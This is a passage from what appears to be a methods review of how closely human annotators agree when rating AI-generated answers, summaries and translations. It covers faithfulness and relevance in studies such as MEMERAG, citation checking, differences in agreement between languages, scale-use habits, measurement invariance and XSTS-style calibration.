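| Answer | With the passage (A / B) | No passage, both believe the myth (A / B) | No passage, only A believes it (A / B) |
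|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it is far too narrow." | 5 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
| "Yes, astronauts have seen it from there." | 1 / 1 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 1 |
| "No, it is too narrow, though it is over 20,000 kilometres long." | 4 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 |

Without a source passage, a better-informed annotator can make the ratings look less reliable. Two annotators who both believe the myth agree perfectly, although all their scores are wrong, and agreement drops sharply if one of them knows better.

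The passage settles the first two answers even for annotators who believe the myth. Annotators disagree slightly about the third because it gives the wall's length, which the passage doesn't mention, and they have to decide how much a true but unsupported detail matters.

Annotators without a passage can look the answer up, but they may consult different sources or give up at different points. Alam and colleagues report high agreement on answers that were apparently rated without passages, so we can't tell whether the annotators agreed because they knew the facts or because they lacked the same knowledge.

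### Experts without a fixed source

The problem remains even when the raters are experts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports, using any literature they liked. Each specialist proposed six questions in their own field and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which the researchers had deliberately made false.

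The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly. Only 23 of the claims were true, so someone who rejected every claim would have been correct on about 84% of them. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and since at most 23 could have been on true claims, at least 33 were on altered ones.

The specialists then reviewed the same claims with an AI agent's verdict and evidence beside them. After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, their accuracy reached 90.9%. In the first round, the specialist had been right and the agent wrong on 23 claims, and the specialist kept the correct answer on 19 of them, so they weren't simply deferring to the agent. On another 16 claims both were wrong, so a search for disagreements would have missed these errors, and no specialist corrected any of them.

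### How MEMERAG collected its ratings

In *MEMERAG*, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) studied answers that annotators could check against passages. They took questions in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi from MIRACL, a collection in which people wrote questions in their own language instead of translating English ones. They removed questions whose answers change over time, such as who is president of Spain, because passages from different years could contradict one another.

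For each question, the annotator saw five Wikipedia passages, at least one of them relevant. Together the five passages averaged 455 to 614 words, depending on the language. Five language models wrote the answers. The final set has 250 answers per language, 50 from each model, and 2,322 sentences in all.

Annotators judged each sentence separately. They rated its faithfulness by deciding whether the passages supported it, regardless of their own knowledge, and judged its relevance to the question regardless of the passages. For faithfulness, they followed a flow chart to one of three coarse labels: supported, not supported or challenging to determine. Ten finer labels gave the reason, with three for supported sentences (direct paraphrase, logical conclusion and "other") and seven for unsupported ones, including contradiction, new information and wrong reasoning.

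Relevance had three labels: directly answers the question, adds context, or unrelated. The first two counted as relevant. For a question about when Julia Child wrote *Mastering the Art of French Cooking*, a sentence naming her co-authors was labelled as adding context, although it doesn't give a date.

Llama 3 70B highlighted passages that might support each sentence, so some of the agreement may come from annotators seeing the same suggestions, as with the AI help in MSumBench. The model had also written a fifth of the answers, so it was sometimes highlighting possible support for its own sentences.

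AC1 was 0.45 in an early English pilot and 0.81 after the team introduced the flow chart, the two levels of labels and the "challenging" option. These figures aren't fairly comparable, because the 0.45 included disagreements about the type of error and the 0.81 covers only the coarse labels.

### Agreement on very few sentences

Most answers had one annotator. Three people rated ten answers per language, which amounts to between 13 and 31 sentences.

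| Language | Sentences | Faithfulness, coarse (AC1 / Fleiss' kappa) | Split sentences | Faithfulness, finer labels (AC1) | Relevance, coarse (AC1 / Fleiss' kappa) | Split sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 |
| German | 31 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.95 / 0.73 | 2 |
| Spanish | 20 | 0.91 / 0.76 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 |
| French | 23 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.63 | 2 |
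| Hindi | 17 | 0.89 / 0.70 | 2 | 0.18 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 |

The paper doesn't report how many sentences split the annotators two to one. The numbers in the table are calculated from AC1 and kappa, assuming annotators used only two coarse labels for these sentences. They match the published coefficients in every language.

The English result depends on one dissenting label out of 39. If one annotator had also dissented on a sentence that all three rated as supported, AC1 would have dropped from 0.93 to 0.86 and kappa from 0.77 to 0.61, so differences of this size between languages mean very little here.

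In French, annotators disagreed on two sentences for faithfulness and two for relevance. Kappa is much higher for faithfulness (0.88 against 0.63), while AC1 is slightly higher for relevance (0.93 against 0.89). The coefficients differ because nearly all the sentences were relevant, but many were unfaithful.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Annotators split on the coarse verdict for only 11 of the 104 sentences, but agreement falls sharply on the finer labels. Most of the additional disagreement must therefore be about why they reached the same verdict. If the Eastmere article says that pedestrians can still cross the bridge and an answer says "You can walk to the other side", two annotators may both consider the answer supported, but one may call it a paraphrase and the other a logical conclusion.

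The Hindi figure of 0.18 is especially weak, since annotators who picked labels at random, in the proportions found across the Hindi data, would get an AC1 of about 0.21.

Annotators labelled 41.2% of English sentences as logical conclusions, but only 5.7% of Hindi ones. Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute such differences to the questions and to how accurate the models were in each language. But most answers had only one annotator, and people given the same sentence often chose different reasons, so the annotators' habits could explain much of the gap. The labels are better suited to testing whether an automatic evaluator can find unsupported sentences than to testing whether it can identify what is wrong with them.

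An extended set of 150 questions per language gives more reliable evidence. Five people annotated every sentence, and they had no "challenging to determine" option, so they had to judge even doubtful cases.

| Language | Sentences | Faithfulness, coarse / finer labels (AC1) | Relevance, coarse / finer labels (AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 226 | 0.83 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 0.90 |
| German | 272 | 0.75 / 0.47 | 0.92 / 0.79 |
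| Spanish | 276 | 0.91 / 0.39 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| French | 370 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
| Hindi | 208 | 0.91 / 0.33 | 0.98 / 0.92 |

The gap in agreement between coarse and finer faithfulness labels remains in every language, but the order of the languages changes. English had the highest agreement on the finer labels in the small sample and is third here. French agreement on the coarse labels is 0.72, down from 0.89. Part of the drop may come from removing the "challenging" option, but French annotators had used it for only 0.2% of sentences in the main set.

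### Checking citations

Many RAG systems cite a passage after each sentence, which tells the annotator where to look. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on nearly 11,000 pairs of a sentence and its first cited passage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology trained the judges, who rated whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support. The judges matched GPT-4o on 56% of pairs when they worked alone and on 72% when they could see its label. Some of the increase probably came from judges accepting GPT-4o's labels, though the two conditions also covered different topics.

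An independent judge re-examined 537 pairs on which the first judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. For pairs judged without GPT-4o's help, the new judge matched the first judge 31% of the time and GPT-4o 51% of the time. The corresponding kappas, −0.03 and 0.29, cover only those disputed pairs, so they don't measure how often people agree in general. A rough upper limit is possible, though. If the new judge had agreed with every label that the first judge and GPT-4o shared, the two people would have matched on

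56% + 31% × 44% ≈ 70%

of all pairs.

Some human judges overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others found support that wasn't there. One judge marked a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported, although the printed passage doesn't mention Styles. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes relied on memory. Even with the passage on the screen, then, an annotator can end up judging whether a sentence is likely to be true instead of whether the passage supports it.

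Annotators can verify claims faster when citations are shorter, because they have less text to search. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), three annotators checked 255 claims from each of three systems, with a kappa of 0.68. They took 31 seconds to verify a claim when the system cited a whole passage, 14 when it cited a short stretch of text, and 9 with the shortest citations.

In *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), annotators first decide whether each statement in an answer comes from the retrieved passages, the user's question, an earlier part of the answer, or the model's own knowledge. They rate citations only for statements based on the passages, marking which citations they would remove or add and then scoring the citations from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.980 for the origin of statements and 0.774 for the citation scores. The second figure is high for a five-point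 scale, perhaps because annotators listed the faults before choosing a score. The scores also varied enough for high agreement to show up in alpha, with 62% at 5 and 10% at 1.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term "citation faithfulness" only when the cited document led the model to make its statement. Annotators can't see whether it did, just as they can't see the reasoning behind an explanation.

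In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated 100 answers for faithfulness, with an average score of 4.78 and an alpha of 0.01. The paper attributes the low alpha to the bunched scores, but alpha would have been 1 if all three had marked down the same few answers by the same amount. The annotators evidently didn't agree on which answers fell short.

Even so, their average scores correlated at 0.59 with an AI judge's. If one annotator's scores had a reliability of only 0.01, the average of three annotators' scores could hardly have a correlation above about 0.17 with anything. One annotator may have been consistently harsher, which would lower alpha without changing the ranking of the averages.

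Small disagreements about sentences also become larger disagreements about answers when the answers are long. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) labels sentences, then gives the whole answer the strictest label any sentence received. If two annotators each wrongly flagged 5% of sentences at random in faithful ten-sentence answers, they would agree on about 90% of sentences but only 52% of answers. The paper reduces such noise in part of its data by collecting up to six annotations when the first ones conflict.

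### Whether experts agree on what an answer needs

As with summaries, annotators who judge informativeness have to decide what the answer should have included, and better citations can't help them decide. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank three long reports on the same research question, nearly always in computer science. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs of reports, with ties allowed as a verdict.

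Agreement between the experts rises from 55% to 82.9% when Hwang and colleagues give credit for cases in which only one expert called a tie. They describe this as half credit, but half credit could raise agreement to no more than 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts preferred opposite reports about 17% of the time, less often than they disagreed over whether there was a tie. Ties also caused most of the disagreements between annotators in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024).

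The experts weighted qualities differently. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) describes a similar conflict between completeness and conciseness and concludes that a single overall score isn't meaningful.

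Experts can also have different ideas of a complete answer without contradicting one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts wrote long answers about cancer research papers, and their points were compatible but concerned different aspects of each paper. An annotator who expected one expert's points could mark down another expert's good answer as incomplete.

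Giving annotators a reference answer removes much of their freedom in deciding what makes an answer good. In *LFQA-E* (2024), annotators picked out the key information in a reference and checked which of two answers covered it better. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three experts scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how well it matched the reference.

| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
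|---|---|---|
| *Attributable by Construction* | Whether cited text supports a claim | Kappa 0.68 |
| Xu and colleagues | Quality of a statement's citations | Alpha 0.77 |
| *LFQA-E* | Which answer better matches a reference in facts and completeness | Kappa 0.65 |
| *Judge's Verdict* | How fully an answer matches a reference | Kappa 0.79 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Which report is better overall | Same verdict on 55% of pairs |

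The figures come from different texts and measures, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. But ratings of completeness against a reference aren't obviously less stable than ratings of support against a source. Informativeness ratings become unstable when annotators must supply their own standard, as faithfulness ratings do when there is no source passage. A reference answer gives annotators a shared standard, as a list of key facts does for a summary, but that standard may not be the right one.

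None of these studies measures agreement on faithfulness and open-ended completeness for the same answers. Hwang and colleagues had experts rate the criteria separately, but only one expert rated each report. The 55% may reflect disagreements about citations and style as well as content.

How useful people find an answer also doesn't show how faithful it is. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that physicians' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions didn't correlate with the quality of the citations.

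### Why relevance was easier in MEMERAG

Relevance in MEMERAG is much narrower than informativeness. An annotator judges one sentence against one question and doesn't consider what the answer leaves out. In one Hindi example, the question was which noble gas doctors use to treat cancer, and the answer was that the passages don't mention one. The label was "directly answers the question", although a reader still wouldn't know which gas it was.

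An annotator judging relevance needs only to compare the answer with the question, which is usually a single line. Judging faithfulness may require them to search several hundred words of source text and decide whether an inference is justified.

The coarse relevance figures still exaggerate the difference, because few sentences were unrelated to the question (2.2% in English). Two annotators who ignored the texts and used "unrelated" that often would get an AC1 of about 0.96 for relevance. The same calculation for English faithfulness gives only 0.22. The perfect kappa for English relevance is also doubtful, because kappa is undefined if none of the 13 sentences was unrelated. Kappa was undefined in two of the three experiments in *ragR* (2026) because both annotators rated every answer fully relevant.

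The finer relevance labels are better evidence of agreement because two of them were common. Annotators labelled 65.2% of English sentences "directly answers" and 32.5% "adds context". Random labelling in these proportions would give an AC1 of about 0.39, but the five annotators reached 0.90, so they could reliably distinguish an answer from background information.

That may depend on MEMERAG's short answers to factual questions. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts marked irrelevant paragraphs in long reports, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with an AI judge's. The rankings matched on 43.3% of pairs when the questions were near the expert's field and 54.7% when the experts had written the questions. When experts reviewed the disagreements, those who had written the question were less likely to adopt the AI judge's answer and more likely to call the difference subjective.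 Specialists can disagree about whether a paragraph of background is necessary.

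## How agreement differs between languages

In two collections of machine-written explanations, annotators used the same four criteria in Arabic and English, and they agreed more closely in English in both collections. For the explanations of propaganda in PropXplain, *ProBel* reports an agreement index (r\*wg) of 0.89 to 0.92 in Arabic and 0.94 to 0.95 in English. If the variance was divided by n − 1, two annotators typically differed by 0.8 to 0.9 points in Arabic and 0.6 to 0.7 in English. For explanations of memes, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* reports an average above 0.83 for Arabic memes and above 0.92 for English ones.

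In both cases, the data differed in much more than language. The Arabic propaganda data combines news paragraphs with posts about the Israeli–Palestinian war, while the English data consists of sentences from news articles. About 64% of the Arabic texts contain propaganda, compared with 28% in *ProBel*'s English collection, which is larger than the one that people rated. An explanation of a propagandistic text has to show how particular words influence the reader, which probably gives annotators more to disagree about than an explanation of why an ordinary sentence is harmless.

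The English advantage disappeared when annotators marked the propaganda itself. On a measure designed for labelled passages, their marks matched the final, expert-reviewed ones about equally well in Arabic (0.546) and English (0.535).

The explanations of the Arabic memes were in English, so the meme figures are not a comparison of Arabic text with English text. The tasks also differed, since the explanations concerned propaganda for the Arabic memes and hate for the English ones.

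The meme paper also reports new ratings of GPT-4.1's step-by-step reasoning about 200 memes from each collection, with three people scoring each item. Agreement (r\*wg) was 0.87 to 0.89 for the Arabic memes and 0.91 to 0.92 for the English ones, but average ratings were also higher for English (4.63 to 4.67, against 4.28 to 4.55), which left less room for disagreement. For faithfulness, the disagreement implied by r\*wg is 19% of the greatest variance possible at that average for the Arabic memes and 27% for the English ones. By this standard, annotators agreed more closely about the Arabic memes on faithfulness and plausibility, but not on clarity or informativeness.

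It's also uncertain whether the scores distinguished the items in either language. The paper reports a spread of about 0.3 around each average. If this is the standard deviation of the items' average scores, it is smaller than the 0.35 to 0.38 that random disagreement among three annotators would produce for faithfulness even if all the items were equally good. One consistently harsh annotator could also explain why the spread is smaller. Two AI judges that scored the same kind of reasoning agreed slightly more on the Arabic memes (0.95 against 0.94).

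Alam and colleagues report no human agreement figures by language for OmniScore-Bench, so it can't show whether annotators agree more in some languages than in others. They report only the errors of automatic evaluators, which range from 0.66 points in Hindi to 0.90 in Arabic. But about half of the Arabic items are summaries, compared with a quarter of the Hindi items, and the small models make their largest errors on summaries. If the error depended only on the task, mxbai-large would be off by about 0.76 points in Hindi and 0.88 in Arabic, so the mix of tasks could account for about half of the gap.

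### Studies in which English is not highest

Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*, found that annotators agreed least in English, out of eight languages. Crowd workers compared machine-written news summaries with human-written references on two criteria, focus and coverage. Focus is how much of the machine's summary also appears in the reference, and coverage is how much of the reference appears in the machine's summary. For both, workers answered the same question, how much of one text's information the other contained, on a slider from 1 to 100. They never saw the article, so neither criterion measures faithfulness to the source.

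Three workers scored each pair of summaries. The agreement figures below are correlations between one worker's score and the average of the other two.

| Language | Focus | Coverage | Average result on control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.47 | 0.46 | 90% |
| Spanish | 0.60 | 0.61 | 95% |
| Russian | 0.60 | 0.64 | 98% |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.60 | 92% |
| French | 0.63 | 0.65 | 98% |
| Indonesian | 0.64 | 0.63 | 97% |
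| Turkish | 0.74 | 0.79 | 97% |
| German | 0.78 | 0.83 | 90% |

Harsh or lenient scoring can't explain the English result, because Koto and colleagues converted each worker's scores to a common average and spread before comparing them. Performance on the control items doesn't explain it either. These items were pairs of unrelated summaries, which should score 0, and pairs of almost identical ones, which should score 100. English and German workers did equally well on them, although their agreement was at opposite ends of the table.

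Differences between the summaries may explain the high agreement at the top of the table better than the low agreement at the bottom. German and Turkish summaries overlapped most with their references on an automatic measure of shared word pairs. Workers would have found them easy to rank if some nearly copied the reference and others missed it completely. But the Russian summaries shared almost no word pairs with their references, yet workers agreed more on them than on the English ones.

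Automatic scores also tended to match the human ones better in languages where the workers agreed more. The best version of BERTScore correlated at 0.91 with the German focus scores and 0.62 with the English ones. Koto and colleagues suspect that such differences mostly reflect the quality of the human scores. The evaluator errors that Alam and colleagues report for each language may also reflect the quality of the human scores.

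Large differences between languages aren't inevitable. Among the trained, full-time raters of *SEAHORSE*, pairwise agreement stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 in all six languages.

### Steady adequacy, unsteady fluency

Bayarsaikhan, Kim and Chang (2026), in *CoPiT*, tested translation from Mongolian, written in its traditional script, into English, Korean and Russian. Six native Mongolian speakers who also knew the target language rated the output of 14 systems on five-point scales.

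| Target language | Adequacy (alpha) | Fluency (alpha) | Fluency in the two batches (alpha) | Fluency scores equal or one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.38 and 0.20 | 73% |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.58 and 0.14 | 78% |
| Russian | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.55 and 0.74 | 81% |

Bayarsaikhan and colleagues attribute the low fluency figures to differing ideas of what sounds natural and to annotators who favoured one end of the scale. Both explanations are plausible. Annotators could check adequacy against the original, which was in their native language. To judge fluency, they had to recognise what sounds natural in a language they had learned, and they may have known Russian better than English or Korean.

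Alpha is also higher in Russian partly because it rises when the outputs differ more, and the Russian translations varied more in quality. The variance of the systems' average fluency scores was 1.2 in Russian and about 0.65 in English and Korean. Many Russian translations were so bad that their systems averaged close to 1, while the best system averaged 4.4. By a rough calculation, if the English translations had varied as much as the Russian ones and the annotators had disagreed just as much, English alpha would have been about 0.40 instead of 0.26. The rest of the gap between the two languages must come from closer scores in Russian, where more of the scores were indeed within a point of each other.

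All of these figures come from three articles totaling 12 sentences. Every published average is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that each system got nine scores per criterion, from three people on three articles. Each alpha would then measure agreement on about 42 rated texts.

### Six Indian languages

*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) presents ITEM, a collection of rated summaries and translations in six Indian languages. The source articles came from XL-Sum and the source sentences from FLORES, two of the sources for OmniScore-Bench. Three language models wrote the summaries and translations, so the raters were certainly judging machine output. Two native speakers per language scored every text from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlations between their scores.

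| Language | Summary faithfulness | Summary focus | Summary coverage | Summary coherence | Translation adequacy | Translation fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Bengali | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Tamil | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Telugu | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Marathi | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
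| Gujarati | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Agreement on adequacy varied, unlike in the Mongolian study, and agreement on faithfulness ranged from 0.45 to 0.85. Hindi has far more text and language technology than most of the other languages, but its annotators were among those who agreed least.

Kulkarni and colleagues calculated these correlations after removing the items on which the annotators disagreed most, which reduced the collection from 5,400 items to 5,175. Removing only 4% of items can greatly increase measured agreement. Suppose two annotators differ by three points on 4% of the items, and on the rest they give the same score half the time and differ by one point the other half. If the scores have a variance of 1, alpha is 0.58 with every item included and about 0.75 without the 4%. The published figures therefore describe agreement only after the removal. The removal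 may also have hidden differences between languages, since the language with the most disagreements would have lost the most items.

A few very bad texts can also raise a correlation. Kulkarni and colleagues flagged between 44 and 61 Bengali summaries as outliers on faithfulness, focus and coverage, and none on coherence. Correlations were at least 0.80 on the first three criteria and only 0.40 on coherence. The Bengali annotators may have agreed mainly about which summaries were terrible. Outliers don't explain every high correlation, though, because the correlation for coverage in Gujarati was 0.86 with no outliers.

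Scores for faithfulness, focus and coverage also correlated closely with each other, and less closely with coherence. High agreement on all three in Gujarati is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than three. The scores may correlate because a summary that invents a story usually also contains irrelevant content and misses the main points, or because of a halo effect, where annotators' overall impression of a summary influences every score.

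### Instructions and annotators

The OmniScore-Bench guidelines are printed in English. If annotators for other languages worked from that text, some may have misread distinctions that depend on words such as "mostly" and "reasonably". A translation could also change these distinctions if its word for "mostly" is stronger or weaker than the English one.

Koto and colleagues had native speakers translate the instructions but left the worked examples in English for the Indonesian and Chinese workers. Workers within each of these groups still agreed more closely than the English-speaking workers did, so English examples don't necessarily cause low agreement. To isolate the effect of the instructions' language, a study could randomly give annotators of the same language either English or translated instructions for the same items.

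The effect of the choice of annotators is harder to separate from that of the language. When a study has two annotators per language, as in ITEM and OmniScore-Bench, it measures how well those two people agree. In the Mongolian study, alpha for Korean fluency was 0.58 in one batch and 0.14 in the other, a larger gap than the overall one between Russian and English. Small samples of texts add to the uncertainty, and in MEMERAG the order of the languages changed with a larger sample.

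Recruiting at least two groups of annotators for each language would show how much of the variation comes from the annotators. If two Hindi groups differ from each other as much as they differ from the Bengali groups, there is no reason to attribute the difference between Hindi and Bengali to language. The groups would also need to come from similar sources. In Koto and colleagues' study, the English workers lived in the United States, and the differences in work quality between languages largely matched earlier findings from the same crowdsourcing site. The low English figure may therefore reflect who did English tasks on that site.

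### The quality of the texts

Language models write better in some languages than in others, so comparing agreement between languages often also means comparing good texts with bad ones. Good texts tend to raise r\*wg but lower alpha and correlations, so which of two languages shows higher agreement can depend on the measure.

Hindi translations in ITEM had the highest ratings of the six languages, but their annotators' adequacy scores correlated at only 0.54, tied with Bengali for the lowest. Kulkarni and colleagues also compared the two Hindi annotators with a panel of five experts on 20 items. One annotator was within a point of the panel's average on 92.5% of the scores, and the other on 85%. The annotators may have judged the translations competently but seen too few bad ones for their scores to correlate strongly.

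ITEM probably used the same 150 English sentences for all six languages, since the average source length is the same for each. Adequacy correlations still ranged from 0.54 to 0.78. Using the same source texts removes one difference between languages, but a sentence can get an excellent translation in one language and a poor one in another, so comparing agreement also requires outputs of similar quality.

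Researchers can make the texts rated in different languages more similar in quality by introducing the same errors into them. They might take accurate summaries of one article in each language, then change the same number, remove the same fact and reverse the same claim. Every language would then have examples of each kind of error, much like Mondshine and colleagues' damaged summaries. If agreement still differed between languages, the overall quality of the texts would be unlikely to explain it.

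### Dialect and norms of style

People who share a language may disagree about what makes writing good. A summary in formal standard Arabic may seem clear to one reader and stiff to another, and a word that is ordinary in Morocco may puzzle someone in Iraq. Such differences should affect ratings of clarity much more than ratings of faithfulness, since annotators can check a date or a name against the source whichever dialect they speak.

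Some judgements depend on values as well as language. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) had native Arabic speakers from five countries rate how culturally appropriate AI answers were. Three people, usually from different regions, scored each of 9,738 answers from 1 to 5. Their scores differed by one point on average, and weighted kappa was 0.54. Agreement was lowest on gender and politics.

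Each of the 50 most disputed answers received at least one score of 1 and one of 5. The annotators had to explain their scores in writing, and in almost all of these cases both sides gave coherent explanations. Some thought an appropriate answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position, while others wanted a balanced account, so more careful reading wouldn't make their scores agree.

These ratings concern appropriateness, so they don't show how closely Arabic speakers agree about faithfulness. But the four OmniScore-Bench criteria leave some room for the same kind of disagreement. Annotators judge plausibility by whether a text is reasonable in its context, and informativeness by whether it is useful. Readers with different views could easily give different scores to an answer about marriage customs.

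Altinisik and colleagues don't compare agreement within regions with agreement between them, which would be the obvious way to test whether regional norms affect the ratings. If two Egyptians agree about clarity much more often than an Egyptian and an Algerian do, regional norms are a likely cause. But if the gap is just as large for faithfulness, differences in the annotators' training or care are a more likely explanation.

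### Habits in using rating scales

People use the same rating scale differently. Some prefer the ends, others prefer the middle, and some give generous scores to nearly everything. Survey researchers call these habits response styles, and how common each one is varies between countries. In several comparisons, respondents in Japan and China chose the middle of the scale more often than respondents in the United States. The language of the questionnaire can also matter, since people may give more moderate answers in a second language than in their own.

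Response styles can change an agreement figure even when the underlying opinions are equally far apart. Suppose one annotator likes a summary and another is unimpressed. Two cautious annotators might rate it 4 and 3, which gives an r\*wg of 0.875, while two who use the whole scale might rate it 5 and 2, which gives −0.125.

National averages are weak predictors of how individual annotators rate, because people in the same country vary a great deal. Two harsh Nepali annotators aren't evidence of a Nepali habit, since they may just be harsh individuals.

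Researchers can remove much of the effect by standardising each annotator's scores, as Koto and colleagues did. Each score then shows how many standard deviations a text was above or below that annotator's own average. But this sets every annotator's average to 0, so it also removes any real difference in quality between two languages.

### Measurement invariance

Survey researchers use the term measurement invariance for the conditions under which scores mean the same thing in different groups. For ratings in a particular language, a simple model is

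score = a + b × quality + error

Here a is the general level at which annotators score, and b is how strongly their scores respond to quality. Suppose true quality is measured on the same 1–5 scale, and texts in three languages each get a mean score of 4.2. In the first language, a is 0 and b is 1, so the average quality is also 4.2. In the second, annotators add half a point to every score, so the average quality is only 3.7. In the third, a is 2.2 and b is 0.5, so the average quality is 4.0, and a one-point improvement in quality raises scores by only half a point.

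Three levels of invariance matter here:

- **Configural invariance** means that the same questions measure the same quality in each language. It fails if annotators in one language treat plausibility as believability and those in another treat it as factual accuracy.
- **Metric invariance** means that b is also the same. Researchers can then compare differences, such as how much better one system is than another in each language.
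- **Scalar invariance** means that both a and b are the same. Only then can they compare the means themselves.

The usual test is a factor analysis that covers all the groups at once and checks whether the model fits the scores noticeably worse when a and b are forced to be the same in every group. OmniScore-Bench has only one question per criterion, which is too few for this test. Researchers could treat the four criteria as four questions about overall quality, but this would hide the differences between clarity and faithfulness.

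If annotators in one language scored every question half a point too high, the test would usually miss the error, and the texts would appear better than they are. To detect this shift, researchers need something outside the ratings whose quality is the same for every group.

High agreement within a language doesn't help here, since two annotators who are equally generous agree perfectly.

### How XSTS makes scores comparable

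Researchers at Meta developed XSTS (cross-lingual semantic textual similarity) to compare translations across language pairs. Annotators answer a narrow question, and all of them score a shared set of texts.

Annotators compare the original sentence with its translation and score only how closely the meanings match, from 1 to 5. A 1 means the sentences have very little in common. A 2 means they share some details but differ in something important, and a 3 means only unimportant details differ. A 4 allows small differences of expression, such as emphasis or formality, and a 5 requires full equivalence. Fluency isn't scored separately, which avoids some disagreements about style.

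Several people score each translation. The researchers take the median of their scores, so that one unusual score has little effect, and then average the medians for each language pair.

Third, annotators for every language pair also score the same calibration items. Each item pairs an English machine translation with an English human reference, and the set includes both good and bad translations. The annotators can all read these items because they work on translation into or out of English.

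Finally, the researchers use the calibration scores to correct the other scores. In the simplest version, they calculate how far a group's average calibration score is above the common average (3.0 in this invented example) and subtract that amount from the group's other scores.

| Group | Mean for its own translations | Mean for the calibration items | Correction | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
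| Hindi | 4.2 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 3.8 |
| Arabic | 4.2 | 2.9 | +0.1 | 4.3 |

The Hindi and Arabic translations seemed equally good, but the Hindi annotators gave more generous ratings. Correcting for this puts the Arabic translations half a point ahead.

The correction assumes that annotators are as generous with their own language as with English. Someone might forgive clumsy English but object to the same clumsiness in Hindi, although a focus on meaning should reduce this problem. Subtracting a constant corrects only the term *a* in the formula above. If one group uses a narrower part of the scale, the researchers have to fit a line to its calibration scores instead. A constant can also push a harsh group's mean above 5, so large corrections need a limit.

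Control items don't always make ratings comparable across languages. ITEM's 20 expert-rated texts were different for each language, so they show how well annotators matched experts in their own language but not whether Hindi experts were harsher than Tamil ones. The unrelated and nearly identical summaries in Koto and colleagues' study are better suited to comparing languages, because they should score 0 and 100 in any language. But the researchers used them to screen workers, and scores at the two extremes show little about how people use the middle of the scale.

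The four OmniScore-Bench criteria would need a broader set of shared examples. For faithfulness, every group of annotators could score the same articles and summaries with the same planted errors, either in English or in careful translations. Clarity would be much harder to calibrate, because a translated sentence may not be as easy to read as the original.

### Comparing a mean of 4.2 in two languages

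Mean ratings of 4.2 in Hindi and 4.2 in Arabic can be compared directly only if the annotators rated the same kind of text for the same task, understood the criteria and anchors in the same way, and scored shared calibration items at about the same level. If they scored those items differently, researchers need to correct the means first. To conclude that a system works equally well in both languages, they would also need source texts of similar difficulty.

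The number of annotators matters more than most error estimates suggest. Suppose that annotators' personal scoring levels have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average level of two annotators then has a typical error of

0.3 / √2 ≈ 0.21

and the difference between two such pairs has a typical error of 0.3. Two means of 4.2 could easily hide a real difference of half a point. Rating 5,000 texts instead of 500 wouldn't help, because the same two people would score the additional texts just as generously. With ten annotators per language, the typical error of the difference falls to about 0.13.

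Without calibration, comparing systems within a language is safer than comparing scores across languages, provided the same annotators score every system. Researchers can then check whether the same system scores highest in Hindi and in Arabic. To compare the size of its lead in the two languages, they would also need evidence that both groups of annotators spread their scores equally widely.

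## How training, scale and task design change agreement

Researchers who want closer agreement can change who the annotators are, how they record a judgement and how much text each judgement covers. Several experiments have compared alternatives, though some changed other things at the same time.

### Trained annotators and crowd workers

A 2024 study by Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's ratings of explanations with people's. For the human ratings, people scored 300 human-written explanations for informativeness and clarity on a seven-point scale. The researchers first hired crowd workers in the United States, each with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.139. When they hired graduate students instead, alpha rose to 0.721.

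The students studied examples of low, moderate and high quality from each set of explanations. As a test, they then sorted five explanations into those three levels on both criteria, and had to get at least nine of the ten answers right to pass. Two of the eight candidates failed, and one of them failed again after more training.

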